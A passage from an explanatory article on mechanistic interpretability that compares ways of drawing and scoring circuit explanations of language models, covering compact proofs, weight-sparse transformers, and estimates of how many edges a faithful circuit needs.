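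| Circuit schematic | Classes of attention heads | One task | MLP layers and differences within a class | Gap in logit difference after mean ablation | Researchers, with cut-offs they set by hand |
| Pruned attribution graph | Features at token positions | One prompt | Reasons for attention, inactive features, weak influences | Completeness and replacement scores; matching perturbations | An algorithm, with thresholds set by hand |
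| Supernode diagram | Groups of features | One prompt | Most of the pruned graph and differences within a group | Interventions on whole groups | Researchers, by judgement |

The weight analysis covers the most inputs but is the least readable, unless someone reduces it to a few numbers such as eigenvalues. The schematic gives the clearest account of induction, but it does so by treating a mixture of rules in many heads as two boxes. An attribution graph can cover prompts that nobody has a theory about, but it works badly when the model's behavior depends mainly on where it attends.

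The scores in the table have no common scale, so a higher score doesn't mean a more faithful explanation. The 87% for the two-name circuit comes from ablating heads in the real model. The 0.70 completeness score for the default graph of the acronym prompt comes from a local replacement model, without removing anything from the real one.

The "Sally" graph shows why a completeness score can't be converted into an ablation result, or the reverse. Copying through frozen attention counts as fully explained, so the graph could score well on completeness without explaining why the model chose "Sally". The two-head schematic explains that choice, but if other heads do part of the copying, the schematic could lose much of the logit difference in an ablation test.

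Ameisen and colleagues write that pruning usually lowers the "behavior explained" by only 20%, which could be confusing because the figure measures influence within the graph. Ablating the pruned nodes in Claude could have a much larger or smaller effect on the answer.

The correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual feature effects differs from the other scores because it measures only how well the ranking of effects is predicted. Scores are comparable when the model, prompts, ablation and formula are the same, as in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Completeness scores can also be compared between two graphs of the same prompt. None of these scores measures how well a reader understands the diagram, although Ameisen and colleagues designed their method to reduce the reader's mental effort.

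### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

One way to assess an explanation's compression and accuracy together is to turn it into a mathematical guarantee of the model's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They measured compression by the length of the proof, estimated from the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and accuracy by how close the guaranteed performance is to the actual performance.

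The models have one layer and one attention head. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The researchers found this mechanism in one model and confirmed it in all 151 they trained. The models gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs on average.

The most direct proof runs a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but explains nothing. Shorter proofs use the mechanism to avoid checking every case:

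| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its main paths and check fewer cases | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, though its guarantee is much weaker. The model performs equally well in all three cases, but the proofs establish different shares of that performance.

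The guarantee drops because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits and nine unexplained parts can each shift the lead by up to 1 in either direction. If their effects are independent, they typically add up to about 3, and the model answers correctly. In the worst case they add up to 9, so the proof can't guarantee a correct answer.

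*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. This seems right in principle, and it avoids the problem with the naive two-name circuit, which scored well because its omissions offset each other. But a short proof may still be hard for a person to follow. The guarantee also depends on mathematical skill. Without one technical refinement, the third proof takes about as much computation to check but guarantees only 34.9%.

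Size is the larger obstacle. Gross and colleagues call the unexplained parts structureless errors and found that their worst-case effects compound quickly from one component to the next. They used four-number inputs because those were the longest on which they could still run the exhaustive proof. A guarantee for how Claude completes "Aunt" is therefore far out of reach. The 70.2% is a proven accuracy and is unrelated to the completeness score of 0.70, which is a share of a graph's inputs.

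### Models that are sparse enough to draw

Researchers at OpenAI tried to avoid the trade-off by changing the model instead of the drawing, since a neuron with a few connections is easier to understand than one with thousands. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

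They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At equal task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall prediction error. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, while ablating the circuit badly damaged it.

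One figure shows all 12 nodes and 9 edges of the string-closing circuit, with their weights. An early MLP layer produces one signal that identifies quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the last token. Unlike the attribution graph for "Sally", this diagram shows both why the head attends where it does and what it copies.

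Another circuit that closely resembles induction determines whether a Python variable holds a set or a string, so that the model can choose between `.add` and `+=` after the variable's name. One head copies the name to the place where the code creates the set. When the name appears again, a second head uses that copy as a key to find the place and retrieve the type. The "Aunt Sally" circuit has the same two steps, and this model has few enough weights to trace individually.

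Readers can also use a drawing this complete to predict failures. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. With made-up numbers, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, which may fall below the threshold for a nested list, so the model would close it with only one bracket. The researchers found that the model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability.

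Even these diagrams have limits. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In some cases they merged parts that seemed redundant, and they warn that merging can hide several functions in one unit. The string-closing circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the figure is complete for the task but doesn't show everything the components do.

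The sparse models are also less capable than dense models of the same size, and they are very inefficient to train and run. The researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and doubt that such models will ever match the strongest ones. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two at every layer. This is promising, but as with replacement models, a sparse copy may reach the same output by different steps.

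*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights without starting from a task. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had explanations that passed its tests, far more than in dense models. This could eventually allow diagrams that hold for all inputs, as the Distill weight diagrams were meant to. But Drori found that small circuits in sparse models can be unfaithful, which is a reason to test each diagram separately.

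### How much of a model one prediction needs

Most models in use are dense, so it matters how small a faithful circuit in them can be. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated this for ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. They treat each model as a graph in which, for example, every head has a separate edge for each pair of tokens. Starting from the output, they repeatedly add the edge that contributes the largest share of the activity entering a node. Then they switch off all other edges and compare the predictions.

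Instead of checking only the top answer, they compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens by the total variation distance:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v \left| P(v) - \hat{P}(v) \right|$$

$P$ is the full model's probability for token $v$, and $\hat{P}$ is the subgraph's. A distance of 0 means the two predictions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

Suppose a model gives "Sally" 60%, "Mary" 20% and everything else 20%, while the subgraph gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. The subgraph is perfect if judged by its top answer, which matches the model's, but poor if judged by the distance between the two distributions, which is 0.3. It is far too strong if judged by the logit difference between the two names, which is about 2.9 in the subgraph and 1.1 in the model. A score like the two-name circuit's, which divides the first difference by the second, would be above 250%.

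In the experiments, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. Subgraphs with about 1% of the edges recovered 40 to 60% of the probability. Recovering more took roughly ten times as many edges, and each one added little. The small core of edges lies mostly in early layers, while the later refinements come increasingly from attention heads in later layers.

For a text of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the graph has about five million edges. The core would have about 5,000 and the 1% subgraph about 50,000, whereas a published diagram may have a dozen arrows. These edges differ from those between features in an attribution graph, so the counts don't show that any particular diagram is too small. But they do suggest that a small diagram can at best explain the model's most likely answer, not its full prediction.

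Kervadec and colleagues recommend 0.1% as a rough minimum for a faithful circuit and warn that simple task scores can favour degenerate circuits. They also found that predictions need more computation when the model is uncertain or the predicted word is rare. A confident, common completion therefore probably has a smaller circuit than average, so a paper that presents only a few clear examples may understate typical circuit size.

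The estimates are probably too high in one respect. The method ranks edges by the size of their contribution, not their causal effect, so a better search might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. The test uses zero ablation, and the paper leaves mean ablation for later work.
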